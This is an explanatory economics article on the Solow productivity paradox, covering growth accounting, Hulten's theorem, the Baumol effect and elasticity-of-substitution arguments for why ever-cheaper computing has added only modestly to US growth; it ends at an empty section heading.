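# Why economic growth stayed steady while computing power doubled every two years

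## The two growth rates and why they seem to conflict

For more than half a century, the amount of computing that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Over the same period, output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year, which doubles it every 35 years. It was already growing at about that pace in the 1870s. Economists call this mismatch the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked on it in 1987. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in it. Some economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, arguing that decades of ever cheaper computing did not raise it. Others expect growth to jump once computers can replace labor. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from the United States.

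### Output, productivity and doubling times

Real GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Dividing it by the population gives output per person, the usual rough measure of living standards. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so a country that works longer hours can raise its output per person without raising its labor productivity.

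Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment produce more than before. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) measures only the second, the part of output growth that added labor and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and bakes more bread per baker, its labor productivity rises. Its TFP rises if it gets more bread from the ovens, bakers and flour it already had. Economists usually interpret TFP growth as a sign of better technology or organization, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes errors in the other figures.

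A quantity's doubling time is the number of years it takes to double at its current growth rate. For an annual growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). At low rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so a quantity doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent and about 23 years at 3 percent. The shortcut is less accurate at high rates. At 41 percent, it gives 1.7 years, but the actual doubling time is about two years. Over fifty years, compounding at 2 percent a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7, while doubling every two years multiplies it by more than 33 million.

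### Three meanings of "computing power"

People use "computing power" for at least three quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the computing that a dollar buys, and the total capacity of all machines in use. These have grown at different rates.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, extrapolated a few years of data and forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years, the version people now cite. According to the economist Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a person with a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. That is between 26 and 27 doublings, or about one every two years. The count has kept rising, but each doubling now adds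 less speed than it used to. Until about 2000, smaller transistors also let engineers run chips at faster clock rates. Then heat kept clock rates from rising further, and designers began to use the extra transistors for additional processors that work side by side, which helps only with software that can split up its work.

The price-performance of computing, the number of computations a dollar buys after inflation, has the longest record. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the real cost of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

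Almost all of that fall came after a sharp break, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Before then computing improved by around 3 percent a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which run well below ordinary ones when growth is fast (a quantity that doubles in a year has an ordinary growth rate of 100 percent and a logarithmic rate of 69). Converted to ordinary rates, and comparing the median device of each period with that of the next, the gains in computing per dollar look like this:

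| Periods compared | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–1939 | 1% | 63 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 36% | 2.2 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 83% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus later extended the estimates to 2014 and found that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year since 1940. If that too is a logarithmic rate, a dollar bought about 70 percent more computing each year, doubling every 16 months. Nordhaus had to change the measure of performance as machines changed, from the speed of addition in the early years to suites of demanding programs in the later ones, and left out the cost and benefit of software. Errors in the figures before 1945 may be large. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap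 between 3 percent and 50 percent.

The computing power a dollar buys doubled every year or so in the 1990s, but growth then slowed. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for graphics processors, the chips that now do most AI work, and 2.1 years for the ones used in machine learning. The pace has since picked up. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 gained 49 percent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run slower. Over the whole period since the war, 40 percent a year is a fair and somewhat cautious round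 number.

Total installed capacity has grown much faster than either of the other quantities, at least for AI chips, where the data begin in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth at 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so there is little sign of slowing. But most of this growth comes from spending. The quarterly sales behind the price-performance estimate add up to about $39 billion for 2023 and $196 billion for 2025, in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose about 2.2 times a year while computing per dollar rose about 1.5 times, which together give the 3.3. A country can benefit from better price-performance without giving up other purchases to spend more on computing, so price-performance is the fairest test of whether a technical advance raised growth.

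### The record of output

American output per person has grown at a steady rate over the long run. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put its growth from 1870 to 2024 at about 1.9 percent a year, enough to multiply it by about 18. In a May 2026 talk that shares its title with the paper, Jones plots the same history on a ratio scale, where equal distances mean equal percentage changes, beside a line that rises 2.0 percent a year. Income moved well away from the line during the Great Depression and the Second World War, then returned to it. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during this period, but none of them permanently changed the growth rate.

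Total GDP grows faster than GDP per person because the population also grows. In the United States since the Second World War, population growth has added roughly one percentage point, bringing total growth to around 3 percent a year, which doubles GDP about every 23 years. World output has grown faster still, since it includes poorer countries that are catching up. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that it doubled about every 15 years, which is a little under 5 percent growth a year. He found that growth from 1950 to 2003 was fairly steady, with no speed-up attributable to a particular technology. These figures are old, but they make it less likely that the steadiness is unique to the United States.

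Growth has been steady only over the long run. Labor productivity in American business has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), but whole decades have departed from that average. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports figures from the late 1990s showing that labor productivity grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 percent from 1979 to 1997. At those rates, productivity would double in 21 years and 58 years respectively. TFP growth fell proportionally more, from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent between 1979 and 1994. Labor productivity growth then picked up for about a decade from the mid-1990s, partly because of information technology, and slowed again to 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019.

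Productivity growth has since returned to its long-run average. Figures published in November 2026 and reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) show growth of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. The 3.6 percent in the headline is a single quarter's gain stated as an annual rate, and such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1 percent.

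### The puzzle as an argument

Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," during the slow years, in a review of a book about American manufacturing. Standup Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to page 36 of the *New York Times Book Review* of July 12, 1987. (Many writers credit the *New York Review of Books*, which had no issue of that date.) Solow made a stronger complaint in the sentence just before it, observing that what everyone took for a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, even in Japan. The puzzle in 1987 was therefore a fall in growth. Today, after the rebound of the 1990s and a second slowdown, the puzzle is milder, because growth is about where it always was. Solow's view also changed, and in March 2000 the *New York Times* quoted Solow as saying that computers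 had at last become visible in the productivity figures.

Written out as an argument, the puzzle runs as follows.

1. Computing matters to production. Firms in almost every industry use it, and with more of it they can produce more.
2. The computing that a dollar buys has grown by about 40 percent a year since the 1940s, after growing by about 3 percent a year before.
3. When an input that matters starts to grow that much faster, output grows faster too.
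4. Output growth should therefore have risen.
5. Output growth did not rise.

The apparent conflict depends largely on the change of pace in the 1940s. Computing's growth rate rose more than tenfold, to 40 percent a year, but long-run growth in output per person stayed at 2 percent. If computing had always improved by 40 percent a year, its effect could have been part of that 2 percent all along. Even if only a twentieth of computing's growth had passed through to the economy after the speedup, growth in output per person would have doubled to 4 percent a year.

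In hindsight, steady growth looks more natural than it is. Timothy Taylor, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, asks in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) whether someone who knew in 1970 that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper would have forecast fifty more years of 2 percent growth. Many people would have expected most workers to become obsolete.

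Since the steps cannot all be true together, each explanation of the paradox has to give one of them up or weaken it.

- **Computing's small share of spending.** An input's effect on growth depends on its weight in the economy as well as on its speed, so a small input can grow very fast without raising total growth much; Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, put this first among the standard explanations.
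- **Dependence on other inputs.** Extra computing helps less and less when the work also needs things that computers do not supply, such as a person to decide which problem is worth computing, so step 3 fails even for an input that everyone needs.
- **Mismeasured output.** Growth did rise, on this view, and the official statistics missed some or all of the rise, which makes step 5 false.
- **Slow adoption.** Faster growth does follow from better computers, but only after firms have spent years or decades reorganizing around them, so step 4 goes wrong about the date.
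- **Diminishing returns.** Forty percent more computations a year is far less than 40 percent more useful work, so step 2 counts the wrong thing.
- **Offsetting forces.** Growth would have fallen without computers, and a steady 2 percent is what their contribution looks like once it has made up for the loss, so step 4 compares growth with the past when it should compare it with what would otherwise have happened.

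## How much growth a small, fast-improving input can add

Computing may be too small a part of the economy to have raised growth much. Economists estimate how much an input adds through growth accounting, which splits output growth into a contribution from each input and a remainder, total factor productivity (TFP). Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957, thirty years before his remark about the computer age.

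### How to calculate an input's contribution

An input's contribution to growth is its income share, the fraction of total income that goes to pay for its use, multiplied by its growth rate. Suppose a bakery's income, after it has bought its flour, goes 70 percent to the bakers and 30 percent to the owners of the ovens. With 10 percent more oven capacity and the same bakers, it should bake about 3 percent more bread. If it bakes 5 percent more, the other 2 percent is TFP growth. For a whole economy the sum is

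*growth of output = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + growth of TFP*

where each *s* is an input's income share, each *g* is its growth rate, and the shares add up to one.

The income share serves as the weight because a profit-maximizing firm buys computers until the last one brings in just enough to cover its cost. What firms pay for computers therefore measures what a few more would produce. If computers earn 1 percent of all income, 1 percent more of them raises output by about 0.01 percent. This reasoning assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), and firms that own roughly the right amount of each kind of equipment.

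Most firms own their computers, so no one can observe the rent. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates it as what a machine must earn to be worth owning, which is enough to cover a normal return on the money, wear, and the fall in the machine's price. For personal computers in 1997 these came to 4, 30 and 34 percent of the machine's value, so a computer worth $1,000 had to earn $680 that year. Because equipment that loses value so fast is expensive to own, information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, has a much larger share of income than of wealth. According to *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000), IT made up 3.4 percent of America's tangible capital in 1998 but provided 11.2 percent of the services of capital.

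### Why steady improvement adds a steady amount

Oliner and Sichel estimate that IT capital earned about 3.5 percent of the income of American business outside farming from 1974 to 1990. If all of that capital had doubled every two years, which is growth of 34.7 percent a year in logarithms, it would have added 0.035 × 34.7, or about 1.2 percentage points, to annual output growth. That is a large contribution for such a small input, more than half of the long-run growth of output per person. But it would have stayed at 1.2 points from the first year to the fiftieth, multiplying output by about 1.8 over the whole period.

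Exponential growth in computing should therefore produce steady growth in output as long as computing's income share stays the same. Output growth accelerates only if the doublings come faster or the share rises. If the share in the example rose from 3.5 to 7 percent, computing's contribution would rise from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, the speedup in computing in the 1940s had little effect on output growth. The fraction of computing's faster growth that passes through to output equals computing's share of income. That share would have had to be 5 percent for the speedup to double growth in output per person, but for computer hardware it was only about 1 percent between 1974 and 1990, and lower in earlier decades. At 1 percent, the speedup adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual output growth, which is small compared with the swings from one decade to the next.

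Computer hardware contributed more to growth in the late 1990s mainly because its share of income had risen. Oliner and Sichel found that businesses' stock of hardware grew only slightly faster in 1996–99 than in 1974–90, at 36 percent a year against 31 percent, in logarithms. Its contribution to output growth more than doubled, from 0.28 to 0.62 percentage points a year, as its income share rose from 1.0 to 1.8 percent. By 2005–12 the share had fallen to 1.1 percent, according to *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). Hardware's share has stayed small through an enormous fall in prices, which has to do with how buyers respond when computing gets cheaper.

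### Hulten's theorem

Growth accounting treats computers as something that firms use. Hulten's theorem covers the industries that make them. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when an industry's TFP rises, TFP for the whole economy rises by the same percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP:

*growth of economy-wide TFP = sum over industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth of industry's TFP*

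Economists call these fractions Domar weights, after Evsey Domar. They add up to more than one, because firms sell to each other as well as to final buyers.

Sales to other firms are counted because a more productive supplier lets the economy produce more from the same total labor and capital. Oliner and Sichel illustrate this with computer chips, nearly all of which go into other products. When chipmakers become more productive, they can make more chips with the same workers and factories, or make the same number and free some of those workers and factories for other industries. In 1996–99 American chipmakers' output was worth 0.9 percent of business output, and their TFP grew by 45 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 percentage points a year, a third of all TFP growth in business at the time.

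They inferred the 45 percent from prices. Chip prices were falling so steeply relative to other prices that only large productivity gains could have kept chipmakers in business. Weak demand seems unlikely to explain the fall, because it should have narrowed profit margins, and Intel's rose from an average of 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99.

Like growth accounting, the theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns. It also assumes that labor and capital are already where they produce the most value, so moving a worker from one industry to another does not change total output at the margin. To calculate the effect of a small improvement on total output, economists can therefore ignore how labor and capital move in response.

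A Domar weight, like an income share, measures the extra output from a little more of something at the current mix of inputs. A large change moves the economy to a different mix, where the weight can be different. Consider an economy that produces output from computing and one other input, with computing earning 3.5 percent of income. Suppose the quantity of computing rises 100 million-fold while the other input stays fixed. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers switch to an input that gets cheaper. If σ is always 1, computing's share stays at 3.5 percent and output rises 1.9-fold. If σ is 0.5, the share falls toward zero and output rises by only 3.6 percent. If σ is 2, the share rises toward 100 percent and output rises about 123,000-fold. A 1 percent increase in computing, by contrast, raises output by 0.035 percent in all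 three cases.

Statisticians largely avoid this problem when they measure past growth, because they update the weights over time. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) sets each year's weight to the average of that year's share and the previous year's. The problem returns when someone uses today's share to forecast the effect of a very large change.

### Using computers and making them

Computing therefore adds to growth in two ways, which Jorgenson and Stiroh separate. Industries that use computers get more capital per worker, which economists call capital deepening. An insurance office with better computers can process more claims per hour, so its labor productivity rises, but its TFP does not, because growth accounting attributes the extra claims to the computers. Industries that make computers get more computing power out of the same labor and capital, so their TFP rises, and by Hulten's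 theorem so does the economy's. The two effects can be added without double counting because a computer is part of output in the year a factory makes it and an input in the years an office uses it.

Computers would raise TFP in the industries that use them only if those industries gained more from computers than they paid for. Jorgenson and Stiroh looked for such spillovers and found little sign of them. Finance, insurance, real estate and other services had bought IT heavily, yet their productivity had grown slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh acknowledge that some of this slow growth may reflect the difficulty of measuring what service industries produce.

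Growth accounting identifies which inputs grew, but not why. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* that capital deepening is largely a consequence of TFP growth, since better manufacturing makes equipment cheaper and firms then buy more of it. On that view, much of the gain from using computers also comes from progress in making them.

Byrne and colleagues projected long-run growth by assuming that output in each sector grows at its own constant rate, fast in IT and slow elsewhere, and that firms add capital as it gets cheaper. Labor productivity then also grows at a constant rate, 1.8 percent a year in their central case, with a range from 0.9 to 2.8 percent. In a more optimistic version, IT prices fell a fifth faster than their historical average, which raised the contribution from TFP growth in the IT-making industries only from 0.38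 to 0.46 percentage points a year. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about productivity in the rest of the economy and about the skills of the workforce.

### Why IT capital grows more slowly than transistor counts

The 1.2 points in the example above are based on all IT capital doubling every two years, but measured IT capital has grown much more slowly. IT contributed 0.51 points a year to growth in 1974–90. Dividing that by its 3.5 percent share gives average growth in IT capital of about 15 percent a year, which doubles it in a little under five years.

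According to Byrne and colleagues, chips made up only about 15 percent of computer makers' costs before 1996 and 22 percent afterward. Between 1996 and 2004, chip prices fell by 43 percent a year relative to prices in the rest of the economy, while computer prices fell by 23 percent.

IT also includes software. In Jorgenson and Stiroh's figures, software prices fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 1998, while hardware prices fell by 19.5 percent a year, though official price indexes probably miss some of software's improvement. Because people write software, its cost depends heavily on programmers' pay. By 2005–12 software, the slower-growing part of IT, had become the larger part, with 3.8 percent of business income, more than three times hardware's share.

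Growth in the stock of computers also depends on how much businesses spend. When spending is flat, the quantity they buy grows only as fast as prices fall. BLS reports that businesses' computing equipment grew by 28.6 percent a year in the 1990s, doubling every 2.8 years, and by 5.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, doubling every 12 years. From 2019 to 2024 it grew by 6.1 percent a year. Chips improved faster than that in every period, but the growth accounts use the measured stock of equipment.

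### Estimates for each period

The table shows how much IT added to the growth of American labor productivity outside farming. The figures are in percentage points a year, except in the last column, which gives a growth rate in percent. Both sets of estimates use growth accounting for the gains from using IT and Domar weights for the gains from making it. For the gains from making IT, Oliner and Sichel counted only computers and chips, while Byrne and colleagues also counted software and communications equipment.

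| Estimate | Period | Using IT | Making IT | Total | Labor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1974–90 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.61 |
| | 1996–99 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| Byrne and colleagues | 1974–95 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| | 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| | 2004–12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

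By these estimates, IT was already adding well over half a percentage point a year to growth when Solow wrote in 1987. In a 1994 paper, Oliner and Sichel concluded that there was no puzzle because people had expected too much from such a small part of the capital stock. IT's contribution doubled in the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel later attributed about two-thirds of the rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of that decade to the use of IT and the production of computers. Byrne and colleagues, who compared longer periods, attributed about half of it to IT. Most of the rest came from faster TFP growth in industries that do not make IT, and growth accounting cannot determine whether computers caused that.

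Jorgenson and Stiroh estimated that business IT capital added 0.17 percentage points a year to output growth in 1959–73, 0.35 in 1973–90, 0.40 in 1990–95 and 0.76 in 1995–98. Their figures are lower than Oliner and Sichel's partly because their measure of output also includes the value people get from living in their own homes and using their own cars and appliances, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total. IT's contribution doubled between the first two periods, but economic growth slowed as TFP growth fell from 1.0 to 0.3 percent a year.

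Researchers disagree much more about individual items than about the overall pattern. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the use of computer hardware contributed 0.58 points a year to growth in 1996–98, and compared this with estimates by two colleagues at the Federal Reserve. Karl Whelan got 0.82 for the same years by assuming that most old computers stay fully productive until their owners scrap them. Michael Kiley got −0.27 for 1985–98 by assuming that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, so that a boom in computer buying reduces output by more than the existing machines add. Oliner and Sichel accept that this disruption reduces output but think Kiley's estimate of the loss is too large, because in his model most support and training costs end when the boom does, whereas even old computer systems need a lot of support.

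The most recent estimates, which cover the whole economy, come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles GDP. BEA (2026) found that computers and communications equipment added 0.24 percentage points a year to output growth in 1997–2021 and 0.10 in 2021–24, while software's contribution rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Together, the equipment and software added 0.43 points in the earlier period and 0.39 in the later one. Output grew faster in 2021–24, at 2.7 percent a year compared with 2.3, but the additional growth came from labor. Three years is a short period to judge by, and these three began with the recovery from the pandemic. The 1997–2021 average also combines the IT boom with the slump that followed the financial crisis.

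The shift from equipment to software also appears in BLS's figures for business outside farming. Information processing equipment, which includes some medical instruments and photocopiers, added 0.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the 1990s, 0.2 in 2007–19 and 0.1 in 2024. Software, counted with a small amount of films, books and music, added 0.2 points in both earlier periods and 0.4 in 2024. Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, explain that BLS has no separate category for AI and counts firms' use of it through their software. If AI is already adding to growth through capital, the 0.4 points should include its contribution.

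### The slowdown in the industries that make IT

Byrne and colleagues estimate that the contribution from making IT fell from 0.72 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 to 0.28 in 2004–12, a larger drop than in the contribution from using IT. Chips accounted for about half of the drop, with their contribution falling from 0.37 to 0.14. The contribution from computer hardware fell from 0.17 to 0.04, while that from software barely changed.

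Part of the cause is that manufacturing moved abroad. The share of computers, communications equipment and chips in American business output fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. By Hulten's theorem, a shrinking industry adds less to the country's TFP growth even if it improves just as fast. American firms could still import the cheaper computers and gain from using them. For the same reason, the United States did unusually well while the industry was large. Baily and colleagues attribute the surge in output per hour from 1995 to 2004 mainly to the country's role in the global IT industry. Even with the decline, makers of computers and electronics accounted for over a quarter of American TFP growth from 1997 to 2024, with about 1.5 percent of the economy's value added, according to BEA.

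The other part is that productivity within the IT industries grew more slowly. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, reports that productivity growth in the information and communications technology sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019. Hampton does not specify the country for this figure, though the article's data on business adoption are British. Hampton and the economist Diane Coyle had estimated that, on conservative assumptions, computing was about 100 times cheaper than in 2000. The cost fell more slowly after about 2015, but productivity growth across the whole economy had already slowed from 2008, so a shortage of cheap computing is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

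Hampton suggests that other inputs have become the constraint. A smartphone camera needs a sensor, software to turn its signals into a picture, storage, a network, and apps for editing and sharing, and a faster processor improves only some of these. Firms also need trained staff and a suitable organization to use what they buy. Hampton does not test this explanation against others, such as the possibility that official statistics miss part of the sector's output. But the explanation fits the cost figures for computers, where chips make up less than a quarter of the total.

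## Why computing's share of income did not rise

When an input gets cheaper, total spending on it can rise or fall, because buyers pay less for each unit but buy more units. These two effects nearly canceled out for computing equipment in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2000 the lower prices have outweighed the larger quantities, and computing equipment's share of income has fallen.

### The elasticity of substitution

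The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers raise their use of one thing relative to others when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a firm spends $100 a week on computing, and the price of computing halves while the firm's use of everything else stays the same. If σ is 2, the firm buys four times as much computing and spends $200. If σ is 1, it buys twice as much and still spends $100. If σ is 0.5, it buys 41 percent more and spends $71. If σ is 0, it buys no more, just as a carmaker fits four wheels to each car however cheap wheels become, and its spending falls to $50.

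Computing's contribution to growth depends on its share of income, so steady progress in computing adds the same amount to growth every year only if σ is 1. If σ is above 1, the contribution keeps rising, and if σ is below 1, it shrinks even if computing improves as fast as ever.

### The Baumol effect

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out how fast the shares should move. Imagine an economy that makes two goods, information and handicrafts, from the same inputs. Productivity grows at a rate *h₁* in information and *h₂* in handicrafts. Competition passes the gains on to buyers, so the price of information falls relative to that of handicrafts at *h₁ − h₂* a year, and buyers raise the relative quantity at σ times that rate. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of the two goods' spending shares changes each year by

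*(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)*

In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.25 and one good's productivity grows 10 percent a year faster than that of other goods. The ratio of spending on that good to spending on other goods then rises by 2.5 percent a year, so a good that starts with 2.0 percent of spending has about 2.6 percent after a decade. According to Nordhaus, this is almost exactly what happened to American consumers' spending on computers after 2000, when computers were getting about 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. If σ had been 0.5, the share would have fallen to 1.2 percent. Either way, total growth changes little over a decade. In the example, the larger share raises the annual growth of consumption by only 0.06 percentage points.

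When σ is below 1, spending shifts toward goods whose productivity grows slowly, and the whole economy's growth slows toward their rate. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied the economics of the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in Haydn's time, but their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep attending concerts, concerts take up a larger share of their spending. When σ is above 1, spending shifts toward the fast-improving goods and growth speeds up, which Nordhaus calls growth euphoria.

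The drift has been weak. Nordhaus estimates that it lowered American consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Nordhaus (2015), the first version of the paper, covered a dozen industries with reliable price data. Gasoline accounted for most of the effect, and without gasoline the loss was about 0.015 points. The Baumol effect can explain why rapid progress in one industry did not raise growth, but it is too small to have canceled out a large acceleration from another source.

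### Computing's share since the 1980s

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use official data to track the share of American business income that pays for IT. That share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent by the early 2020s. They argue that a production process with σ below 1 would lead to this pattern, since the economy now spends a smaller share of its income on vastly more computing power.

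More recent data point to a further fall. The March 2026 BLS release does not include the income share, but dividing an asset's contribution to labor productivity growth by the growth of the asset per hour worked gives a rough estimate. The table shows the results for nonfarm business, in percent of income.

| Period | Information processing equipment | Software | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
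| 2000–07 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 2007–19 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

These figures are rough because BLS rounds contributions to a tenth of a percentage point. The 2024 share for equipment could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent. The software column also includes a little income from films, books and music. Still, the fall in equipment's share is too large to be caused by rounding, and other data support it. In BEA's figures for the whole economy, computer hardware's contribution to growth fell from 0.13 percentage points a year in 1997–2021 to 0.04 in 2021–24. If hardware grew by about 6 percent a year, as it did in business, it earned less than 1 percent of income, down from the 1.8 percent Oliner and Sichel estimated for business in the late 1990s.

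The equipment column resembles Jones and Tonetti's series, which suggests that theirs leaves software out. When software is counted, the share is flat instead of falling. Hardware and software are of little use without each other, and hardware improved much faster, so the Baumol effect shifted businesses' IT spending toward software, which people have to write.

Investment in computers has risen by 0.3 percent of GDP since the middle of 2023, according to Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment*. Epoch AI attributes the growth above the 2015–22 trend to AI data centers and notes that this growth closely follows American imports of graphics processors. Computing's share of income measures what all of firms' computers earn, so higher spending on new ones raises it only later, and only if they earn what their buyers hoped.

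### Weak links

Jones argues that σ is below 1, even for something as versatile as computing, because tasks depend on each other. Selling a phone takes design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service, and failure at any one of them can wipe out most of the value of the others. In 1986 a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although almost everything else on board worked. Economists call tasks like these weak links. Even infinite productivity in 17 out of 20 such tasks may add little to total output if the other three don't improve.

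Jones and Tonetti write total output *Y* as a combination of the outputs of many tasks, *Y₁*, *Y₂* and so on:

*Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))*

When σ is below 1, the inner exponents are negative, so a task's term shrinks toward zero as its output grows. The scarce tasks therefore make up most of the sum, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5, because the formula for two tasks is then 1/*Y* = 1/*Y₁* + 1/*Y₂*. Suppose computers do one task, people do the other, and each produces 2 units, so that total output is 1. If computers produce ten times as much, total output rises to 1.82 and computers' share of income falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Another tenfold increase raises total output to 1.98 and reduces computers' share to 1 percent. Even infinite computing would raise total output only to 2. People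 end up earning nearly all the income because their task limits output, even though nothing could be produced without computers.

### What infinite computing would add

Jones and Tonetti derive how much the economy would gain if some of its tasks became infinitely productive. Their answer depends only on σ and on the share of income those tasks now earn.

Let *r* stand for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. Divide all tasks into the ones that will become infinitely productive, with output *C*, and the rest, with output *R*. Total output then satisfies

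*Y^(−r) = a·C^(−r) + b·R^(−r)*

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights. In competitive markets each group's share of income equals its term as a fraction of the total. The first group's share, *s*, is therefore *a·C^(−r)* divided by *Y^(−r)*. As *C* grows without limit, its term goes to zero and only the term for *R* remains. That term made up 1 − *s* of the original total, so

*new Y^(−r) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−r)*

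Raising both sides to the power −1/*r* gives

*new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they put at about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they assume is one third. They reason that about two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and perhaps half of that pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. The table shows the resulting gains in GDP and adds a row for IT equipment, whose share is 3.0 percent.

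| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of income | Gain at σ = 0.25 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| IT equipment | 3% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 14% | 50% | 238% |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 and an input's share of income is small, making that input infinitely abundant raises output by a percentage about equal to its share. Infinite software would therefore give the country a one-time gain of about 2 percent. Even making tasks that earn 95 percent of income infinitely productive would raise output only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

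The results depend heavily on σ, especially for large shares. At σ = 0.9, infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply GDP by 38, and the gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest AI forecasts and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give to weak links.

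Some of the assumptions also lower the estimated gains. The formula keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed, though infinite productivity in cognitive work would free the people who now do it to work on those tasks. If they were all equally useful there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and at σ = 0.5 the gain from cognitive work would be 125 percent, not 50. Most accountants would be less productive as electricians, so the true gain should be between those two figures. The formula also leaves out any gain from faster research, which Jones and Tonetti include in their simulations of future growth. The 2 percent for software is based on the size of the software publishing industry, but by the estimate above, the software that businesses use earns about 4 percent of business income.

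### Estimates of σ for capital and labor

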